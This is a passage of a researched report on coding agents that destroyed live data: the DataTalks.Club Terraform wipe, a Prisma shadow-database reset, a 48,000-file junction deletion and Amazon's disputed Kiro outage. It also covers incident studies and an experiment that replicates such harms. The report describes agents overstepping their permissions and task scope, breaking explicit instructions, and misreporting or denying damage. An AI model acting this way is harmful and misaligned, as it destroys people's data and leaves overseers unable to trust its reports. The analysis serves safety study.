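The agent at PocketOS deleted a disk although its task didn't require deleting anything. In three other incidents from 2026, the agent ran a command that suited its task but affected live data that nobody meant it to touch. The cause of a fourth incident, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, is disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent had chosen to delete a live system, while Amazon blames the access rights of the engineer using the agent.

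### DataTalks.Club: a cleanup with the wrong list

On 26 February 2026 Claude Code deleted the whole course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering, while helping its founder, Alexey Grigorev, move a different website to AWS. The platform, also hosted on AWS, held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the incident in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

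Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list, called a state file, of everything it has built. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list, so what it deletes depends on which state file Terraform is using.

Grigorev had put both websites in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep them apart. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing platform as missing and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

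Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

The agent then wrote that it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead. Its reason was that Terraform had created the resources and so could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent continue. But Terraform had also created the live platform. Both the agent's explanation and Grigorev's consent relied on the false assumption that the state file still described the duplicates.

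Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the confirmation. It removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers that spread traffic between them. The nightly snapshots he had counted on as backups also disappeared.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his costs, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. As in the PocketOS incident, the data survived because the hosting company had a copy the customer didn't know about.

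Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but deleting the platform also required the old state file, which Grigorev brought over from his old computer during the cleanup to try to correct the mistake. If he had left it there, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and Tom's Hardware also attributes it to improper supervision. He knew the tool well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The agent also made mistakes. It replaced the state file with one he had supplied for comparison, then switched to a much broader method of deletion without checking what it would remove. These details come only from Grigorev's account, and he must have worked out the file replacement afterwards, since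 he missed it when it happened.

He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan and carries out deletions himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night an automatic job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

### Claude Opus 5: production as a disposable database

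In July 2026 a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) gives the date as 28 July. The fullest account is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (2026), on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The user had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

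The agent was using Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. To work out the structure that the migrations produce, Prisma empties a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, and replays the migrations in it. According to Prisma, the tool usually creates the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, in which case the user has to supply the address of one. The agent supplied the address of the production database.

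Prisma therefore emptied the production database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, were themselves missing afterwards because the old migrations didn't include them.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing that the address belonged to production but overlooking that Prisma empties any database given to it for this purpose. Clearer names or separate credentials could prevent the first mistake, but preventing the second calls for a safer command. Antipov quotes only messages written after the deletion, so we can't tell from them which mistake the agent made.

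Prisma already had a safeguard against agents that reset databases. In August 2025 it announced that its tool would recognise Claude Code, Cursor and several other agents, and ask for explicit confirmation if one tried to run `prisma migrate reset --force` (Prisma, 2025). In July 2026, eleven days before the incident, it announced the same check for `prisma db push --accept-data-loss` (Prisma, 2026). Both commands are obviously risky from their names, but the agent instead used a comparison command, which became destructive only because of the address it was given.

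In a post promoting its new version, which doesn't need a shadow database, Prisma argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents, and that agents run into the same traps as new users, only faster. Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument, but a person could easily have made the same mistake with the old command. Still, the agent chose the address, and a more careful agent would have checked what the command would do with it.

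The user had given the agent full access to production, had no separate test database, and did not require approval for dangerous commands. In the Reddit post, the user complained that older models had worked on the same project without wiping anything, but a few sessions without data loss are weak evidence that the access was safe.

The user recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and copies stored elsewhere, though the repair took unplanned work. The public record depends on that one Reddit post. The AI Incident Database lists two other reports, but they appear to retell the post. One of them dates the incident to early August, after Antipov's article appeared.

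### How 614 junctions led to 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the post, which has since disappeared. The project was software for analysing historical stock options data, and the files were on the developer's own Windows computer, not on a live service with customers.

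According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer took the precaution of telling the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten of eleven repair jobs without trouble. The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. According to Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

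The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but leads to another folder. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `project\prices`, the same file has two paths, `mirror\prices\2019.csv` and `project\prices\2019.csv`. Deleting the junction removes only the first path, but opening the junction and deleting its contents deletes the original file.

The agent's script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files it found through them. Every deletion would have passed a simple check that the path began with `mirror`. The script should have tested whether a folder was a junction before entering it, or worked out each file's real location before deleting it.

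The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror, so about 87% came from the live project. The script deleted roughly 540 files a second, so even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to limit the damage.

The script had already finished when the agent told the developer *'I broke something'*, which Fadilpašić (2026) uses as a headline. In this case and the Opus 5 case, the agent reported the damage without being asked, which gives the user a better chance of starting recovery quickly. Lemkin and Grigorev had to discover their losses themselves.

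Recovery was difficult because the script had also damaged the `.git` folder, where Git stores a project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents needed to restore them were gone. The developer hadn't kept an up-to-date copy on a remote server, and no hosting company was involved that might have had a hidden backup. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows's saved copies, but it is not known whether either worked.

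Reddit commenters mostly blamed the developer for having no remote copy, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* repeats this criticism. A remote copy would have limited the loss to recent changes. But the agent wrote and ran the faulty script, although the developer had explicitly told it to protect the originals. Even an agent that always tries to follow such an instruction can violate it if it misunderstands which files a command will affect.

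The tool vendor could also have offered more protection. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. A sandbox could have stopped the deletion if the live project was outside the permitted folders. yurukusa, who publishes safety add-ons for Claude Code, also lists an earlier GitHub report of the agent following a junction and deleting a user's entire home directory. If that report is accurate, the danger was known before September.

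The account of the 48,000 files, including the figures from the script's log, comes from one developer. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. The explanation is technically plausible, but outsiders can't examine the script or check how many of the files were irreplaceable.

### Amazon's Kiro and the December outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also uses internally. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that lets customers see what they spend on AWS.

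Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon responded in a public statement on 20 February, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the problem had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action.

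The accounts overlap more than the tone of Amazon's statement suggests. Amazon had told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepted that Kiro played some part. In its public statement, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't confirm or deny that it lasted 13 hours or that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both details rest on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

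flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argues that Amazon's correction actually confirms the core of the story. This goes slightly too far, because Amazon confirms the interruption and the access problem but not the agent's decision. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) treats the agent's actions as central and classes the outage as an AI incident. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it adds no independent evidence.

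The dispute over the second disruption is partly about which division it affected. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", but then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Two controls could have stopped the December deletion. AWS told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, and that users can configure which actions it may take. According to the Financial Times, AWS also normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers involved didn't need that approval. Amazon says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This may explain why the command could run, but it doesn't show whether Kiro requested authorisation first or whether anyone gave it.

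Amazon's claim of user error is much stronger if an engineer read and approved a clear request to delete the environment than if someone had given Kiro general permission to act alone. In the second case, the deletion was the agent's choice, made within limits that were too wide. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. TechTarget likewise presents the outage as a sign that Amazon's engineers didn't always review the AI's work.

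### Whether "user error" rules out "agent error"

Amazon's comparison with other tools is correct about access, but the broad permissions only made the deletion possible. If the reported account is right, the outage also required Kiro to choose that action. Either narrower permissions, which would have blocked the command, or a safer plan would have prevented the outage.

User error and agent error therefore need separate tests. The user's test is whether a careful person would have granted that access and supervised the agent in that way. The agent's test is whether a careful engineer with the same task, information and permissions would have done the same thing. The user and the agent can both fail in a single incident.

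At DataTalks.Club, both Grigorev and the agent made mistakes. Grigorev gave the agent too much freedom and let a broad deletion command run, and the agent changed the state file and didn't check what the command would delete. In the Opus 5 case, the user gave the agent unrestricted access to production, and the agent passed the production address to a command that would empty it. The 48,000-file case looks more like agent error. The developer's main mistake was not keeping a current backup, which made the loss worse but didn't cause the deletion.

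The evidence about Kiro is less complete. Amazon itself says the access was wrong, so the user side fails the test. Whether Kiro also made an error depends on the information it had. Deleting and recreating an environment is common in testing, and might have seemed reasonable if nothing in the task or the system showed that customers depended on it. Deleting the environment is much harder to defend if Kiro had information showing that it was live.

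"User error" also doesn't specify who made the mistake. The engineer with "broader permissions than expected" may not have configured them. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If those accounts are correct, the access partly reflected company policy, and under Jarmak's principle much of the responsibility belongs to the managers who could have changed that policy.

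Amazon's focus on access makes sense as a remedy, since a company can enforce access limits. But customers considering Kiro also need to know how often it chooses a destructive action when a safer one would do. Amazon sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in keeping attention on the user.

Amazon also blamed user error for a March 2026 incident in its retail systems, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That description is more convincing here than in the Kiro case, because a person decided to act on the advice. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is less convincing, because the AI tool supplied the advice. Quinn (2026) criticises the company's two rebuttals in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* and sees them as a shift from "informing" to "coping".

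### Who held which role

| Incident | Agent supplied by | Data hosted by | Access granted by | Main source for the agent's actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DataTalks.Club | Anthropic | AWS | Grigorev | Grigorev's own account |
| Opus 5 database | Anthropic | Supabase | The Reddit user | The user's post |
| 48,000 files | Anthropic | The developer's own computer | The developer | The developer's deleted post |
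| Kiro | Amazon | AWS | Amazon | Four unnamed people |

In the first three cases, Anthropic supplied both the model and the agent, so it could have improved the model's training, the permission rules or both. The deployers were individuals working on their own projects, with no colleague to review a command. In the PocketOS case, one company was responsible for the model's training and another for the permission rules. Amazon had many colleagues available to review commands. It also supplied the agent, ran the infrastructure and employed the engineers, so it was responsible for fixing the problem whether the user or the agent was at fault.

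The usual division into four parties leaves out the makers of the programs that an agent runs. Terraform and Prisma each carried out a valid command as designed. Their makers can't control which command an agent chooses, but they can make the command's target easier to see or remove a dangerous option, as Prisma did with the shadow database.

The first three accounts come from the people who used the agents, and their incentives differ. Grigorev blames himself, which makes his account of his mistakes more credible. The two Reddit users had more reason to emphasise the agent's role, although both disclosed facts that counted against them. In the Kiro case, Amazon has better evidence than any of these accounts. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, which could show what the engineers asked Kiro to do and whether anyone approved the deletion.

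## What collections of incident reports show

Usually only one or two people publicly report an incident, and a single incident doesn't show whether the failure is typical. Several research groups have therefore collected and sorted hundreds of reports. These collections are good evidence of how coding agents fail in ordinary work, but poor evidence of how often.

### From 16,586 GitHub issues to 547 failures

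Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding projects on GitHub, including Claude Code, for reports of unintended harm during everyday use, excluding deliberate attacks. Three language models voted on each of 16,586 issues and kept 789. The lead researcher and two other people then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs without practical consequences, leaving 547 failures. The automatic vote favoured clear cases, so it probably discarded some real failures that users had described badly.

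The two assistants practised the labelling on 100 issues, then labelled another 69 almost exactly as the lead researcher had. An incident could receive several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | Changed a configuration file after the user wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code" |
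| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Left its permitted folder and edited another project |
| Lost track of context | 89 | 16.3% | Relied on an eight-day-old notes file and proposed replacing code that worked |
| Unsupported claim of work done | 86 | 15.7% | Reported reverting a change that was still there |
| Fabricated evidence | 53 | 9.7% | Invented a Git history to explain a crash |
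| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | Called code production-ready despite 16 serious security flaws |

A claim counts as unsupported if nothing shows that the agent did what it reported. It counts as fabricated if the agent also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. Neither label means the model intended to deceive anyone. Al Hasan and Biswas add the last three rows and report 189 incidents, but the number of distinct incidents may be lower because one incident can appear in more than one row.

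One of the most expensive failures began when a developer asked Claude Code to set up a database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for 35 megabytes of development data. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the prices. It also created some other services twice and gave no warning about the cost. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400, when a suitable setup would have cost about $30.

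The database accounts for about $2,250 of that bill. It worked, so it would have passed an ordinary test. The agent should have compared prices, but the developer could also have set a spending alert, which would have limited the loss to about a month's charges.

More than 65% of the 547 incidents arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Bug fixing led to 77 destructive operations and setup to 65. (These add up to more than 134, so some incidents presumably count under both tasks.) Developers may give agents more of this work, so these figures don't prove that the two tasks are riskier than others.

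The researchers rated 326 incidents, nearly 60%, as high or critical on a five-point severity scale. High means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair, and critical means irreversible harm. The Azure bill and the deletion of thousands of lines of code both received the top rating. Systems stopped working properly in 411 incidents, users lost data in 170, security breaches occurred in 101, and somebody lost money in 48.

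The study is less convincing about causes. It attributes 244 incidents to the agent giving the user's instructions too little weight, and explains this by the way a model distributes its attention. But issue reports rarely include a full record of the session, and some of the evidence is the agent's own after-the-fact explanation, such as "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." Lemkin and Crane received the same kind of text. The researchers also tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the harness, but only for 15 incidents, which is too few to generalise from. They assigned nine to the model and six to the harness.

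### 20,574 sessions and the developers' objections

People usually open a GitHub issue only when a problem is serious enough to be worth reporting. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied whole conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code bases, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 by developers who made their logs public.

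The study looked for misalignment, meaning breakdowns that became visible because the developer objected to the agent's work or corrected it. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass with the same model rejected almost half of them. In many of the rejected episodes, GPT-5.4 had flagged something the developer never complained about, or had counted a step as skipped when it was only missing from the log. Two experts checked a sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

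The researchers sorted each episode into one or more of seven forms. They also compared agents built into code editors, such as Cursor, with agents that run in a command line, such as Claude Code.

| Form of misalignment | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
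| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnoses the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Runs a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Many incidents were minor. One developer asked an agent why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Another developer asked an agent to verify that a feature was complete. The agent reported that ten out of ten tasks were finished, but the developer then got an error because a database column was missing.

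In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the Terraform setup of the service that stored the accounts, which destroyed existing users' data. It then prepared further changes that would have deleted the accounts again.

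Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions. That figure is uncertain because GPT-5.4 did worst at labeling severity, matching the experts only 64% of the time. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, such damage stayed below 2% of episodes. This is consistent with 0.07%, but also with a rate many times higher.

The logs show how only 1,504 episodes (9.3%) ended. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching the work.

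However, the study's definition of an episode inflates the 91.5% figure. An episode is included only if the developer objected or corrected the agent, so the study leaves out most errors that an agent notices and repairs by itself. In the complete benchmark logs that Zhao and colleagues read, most successful runs included at least one such repair. The session study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that developers catch many errors agents miss than to the claim that agents seldom catch their own.

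Of the episodes in which command-line agents damaged something, 7.8% affected systems outside the code, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors. Developers tend to give command-line agents larger jobs, including deployment, so the tool may not be the reason for the difference.

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, perhaps partly because the later data has a larger share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. Over the same period, violations of users' instructions grew as a share of all episodes within each of the two kinds of tool. The researchers suggest this may be because model developers can easily reward code that passes tests, while it is harder to measure whether a model follows a user's particular rules.

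### Harm that happened and harm that researchers demonstrated

Collections of incidents often mix accidents with security research. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data, but nobody has documented harm to a customer. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues classifies this case as "demonstrated" and the deletion at Replit as "realized", which means that a real person or organisation was harmed.

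The registry holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. The records cover many kinds of AI agent, including some self-driving systems. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and multiple reports of the same event count as one record.

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
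| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. This percentage depends mainly on how much security research the registry includes. Harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. That share rises to 31% after excluding one security researcher's website, which supplied 75 records, none of them involving actual harm.

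The same mixture can make autonomy look more dangerous than the data justify. In those 336 records, harm occurred in 54% of cases involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants. But vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which almost never involve a victim, account for 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but this comparison can't establish that it does.

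The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Of its 336 records, 81 describe harmful cases, and 34 of those had no attacker. The InjecAgent benchmark tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker. A company could therefore run its agent through all of them without learning whether the agent might delete a database by mistake.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and found 188 cases of direct harm to organisations without an outside attacker. That is about twice the registry's 87, although the periods largely overlap, and the two teams used different search methods and definitions. Cyera and the employer of the registry's creators both sell security products, so each has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious.

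### Why the counts are not failure rates

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that the expected number of incidents in a collection is the product of three quantities: how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely the harm is to be recorded in the collection. If use quadruples, harm per use halves and the chance of recording stays the same, the expected count doubles even though the system has become safer.

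The 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. This is not the share of tasks that agents fail, because GitHub's issue trackers don't record the sessions in which an agent worked without trouble.

Popular products with public trackers also dominate these collections. Claude Code accounts for many of the 547 incidents, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and busy tracker. A product whose customers complain privately to a support desk could fail more often and hardly appear. Large companies' internal incidents could also be undercounted. For example, the outage involving Kiro became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

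An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI, keeps a record and reports it, and the people who run the database then find the report and judge that it fits. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking users to be the most likely to be included, and slow or subtle harm to be left out. A developer can notice a deleted database within minutes, but the one with the oversized Azure database noticed nothing for half a year. The collections therefore probably miss many silent failures, which Mehta could measure only by running hidden tests.

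The people who write incident reports are usually annoyed and often leave out the exact prompt, so readers can't check whether the agent could have misread it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a user who told Google's Gemini CLI to leave recent files alone and to show a list of old ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes. The original instruction had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that the agent could have misread it rather than disobeyed it.

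These filters affect the severity figures. Some kind of system damage occurred in 8.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in ordinary sessions, while systems stopped working properly in 75% of the GitHub issues. The definitions differ, but much of the gap must come from what makes someone open an issue.

### Findings that survive the bias

Even a biased collection of reports can show that a failure happens. Hundreds of reports, many with logs, leave little doubt that agents break explicit instructions, delete things they should keep and misreport their work when nobody is attacking them. This conclusion holds unless a large share of the reports are false.

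Agents also clearly often break instructions. This is the most common failure in both the GitHub issues, at 40%, and the developer sessions, at 38%, although the two studies used different material and methods. It is less certain that this is the most common failure overall, because a developer who wrote down a rule can easily see that the agent broke it and complain, but may fix a small coding error without mentioning it.

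The evidence on false reports of success is stronger because Zhao and colleagues also found such reports in the full logs of benchmark runs, which don't depend on complaints.

Studying a few cases closely can also show how a safeguard failed, which counting many cases can't. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and compared what the user had relied on with what the software enforced. In three episodes, the user had understood a control correctly, but it did not work. One Gemini CLI user had set up 14 rules against dangerous commands, and the tool listed all of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch on two occasions. Someone else on the project reproduced the fault.

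In 17 episodes the control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The harness loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. When the agent edited files through shell commands, it never received the rules, and a damaged file spread into the backups before the user noticed. Under Jarmak's principle, the tool vendor bears most of the responsibility for such a gap, since it can close the gap or at least show it to users.

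Yan chose the 30 cases for their detail and coded them alone, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. No user noticed the problem before the action began, which is expected because an action stopped in time would rarely have qualified as an episode. The finding that 16 users noticed only after the damage is more informative, though well-documented damage was also more likely to be included in the sample.

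Stopping the agent contained the problem fully in only six of the 30 episodes. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its changes with a Git command that discards unsaved work, without checking whether the user had any.

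## An experiment that rebuilt 96 reported incidents

Incident reports leave little doubt that agents delete things they should keep, but they rarely establish why. In November 2026, Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested the reported causes by experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline. They ran agents in each rebuilt incident, then in a copy that lacked only the suspected cause. Five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause present, and in at most 1% of runs without it.

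### A report treated as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues read each report as a claim that some hazard in the agent's surroundings made the harm more likely. For a given model, they measure the hazard's effect as

τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

Here h is the harm and H is the hazard. The "do" means the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves and kept everything else the same. If a model causes harm in 40% of runs with the hazard and 1% without it, τ is 0.39.

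In the rebuilt version of the Replit incident, a user reports that a demo application's executive search is broken. The system prompt imposes a code freeze. According to the project's README, the tests use the same database as the live site, and the test setup deletes and recreates the table of executives. An agent that runs `make test` to check its repair therefore deletes 1,206 live records. (All the data is invented.) The control has the same task and freeze, but its tests create their tables in a temporary database.

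A program then inspects the database to decide whether harm occurred, ignoring what the agent says. This matters because, across the experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

According to the paper, the agents wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This gives a τ of roughly 0.5 across the five models, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna, one of two OpenAI models in the study, never wiped the records in six main runs or 60 repeats, so its τ is zero. In another rebuilt incident, where a cleanup script reached the user's home directory, the same model caused harm in all 30 repeated runs and in none of the 30 controls, which gives a τ of 1.

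Each model normally had only three runs per condition, too few to judge one model on one incident. Even if all three runs with the hazard caused harm and none of the three controls did, that split would occur by chance one time in 20. The researchers therefore pooled the models, giving 15 runs on each side. Harm in seven hazard runs and no control runs would then occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. They call a result "supported" if this probability stays below 5% after a correction for testing many incidents, and "suggestive" if some harm occurred but the result missed that threshold.

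Before testing any model, the researchers ran a script that always took the reckless step. The script had to cause harm in the version with the hazard and no harm in the control. This ruled out rebuilt incidents in which no agent could fail, and controls that were still dangerous.

Rebuilding an incident still involves some guesswork. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had used a "push" on a database it believed was empty, whereas the rebuilt version relies on a test command. The rebuilt version tests whether a shared database leads agents to destroy live records during ordinary work, which is a narrower question than what happened in Lemkin's session. To see how much such choices matter, the researchers had a different model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33, but five of the 11 incidents repeated in one version and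 not the other. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

### A deletion blamed on an agent

AI agents did most of the collecting and building, and a model from another company reviewed each build. They gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected details in another 76. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources.

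One of those two concerned Swedish television. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the fully edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The premiere was about a month away. On 14 October, the headline of *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) presented the agent's role as fact, although the broadcaster TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

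A day later, Tom's Hardware also blamed an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but mentioned in the article that TV4 had investigated and found "the human factor" responsible. Priestley (2026) gives TV4's findings more prominence in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 concluded that a person had deleted the season by mistake, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the season could be edited again, but the launch moved to 2027.

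The public evidence consists of a newspaper's sources and the broadcaster's own inquiry, and the two conflict. TV4's denial goes further than Amazon's statement about Kiro, because TV4 says there was no agent at all.

An experiment could not have settled this disagreement. An agent with server access can delete video files, so a rebuilt version might well have "reproduced" an event that never happened. ROGUE-AI can show that a hazard can cause a certain kind of harm, but only records and witnesses can show that it did so on a particular day. Checking the sources first is therefore essential, and the researchers report that only 29 of the incidents eligible for rebuilding are supported by news stories alone.

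### What the catalogue contains

The researchers excluded cases such as failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, which left 199 incidents in which an action chosen by an agent caused the harm. Coding agents account for 67 of them, more than any other kind of agent.

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and all but one of these involved an attacker. The rest came from companies' own evaluations and from reports of attack campaigns.

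Data loss was the most common harm in real use, with 32 of the 72 incidents. The leading causes were:

| Cause | Incidents with real harm | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong target | 23 | The agent acted on the wrong database, folder, account or amount |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | It took a high-impact step that would normally need confirmation or a limit |
| Goal overreach | 10 | It left the scope of its task to reach its goal |
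| Disregard of instructions | 7 | It broke an explicit rule |

Broken instructions are a far less common cause here than in the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas studied, where they featured in 40% of failures. Much of the difference may come from how the incidents were labelled. The GitHub study allowed several labels per incident, while ROGUE-AI assigns only the cause closest to the agent's decision. An agent that breaks a rule by deleting the wrong database may therefore be counted only under "wrong target". The small gap between the top two causes is also unreliable, because another model that relabelled the 72 incidents chose the same cause in only 55.

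### How often the models repeated the harm

The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents from this catalogue in 108 replications, with more than one replication for some incidents. Each replication usually includes at least one control. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Type of replication | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
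| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
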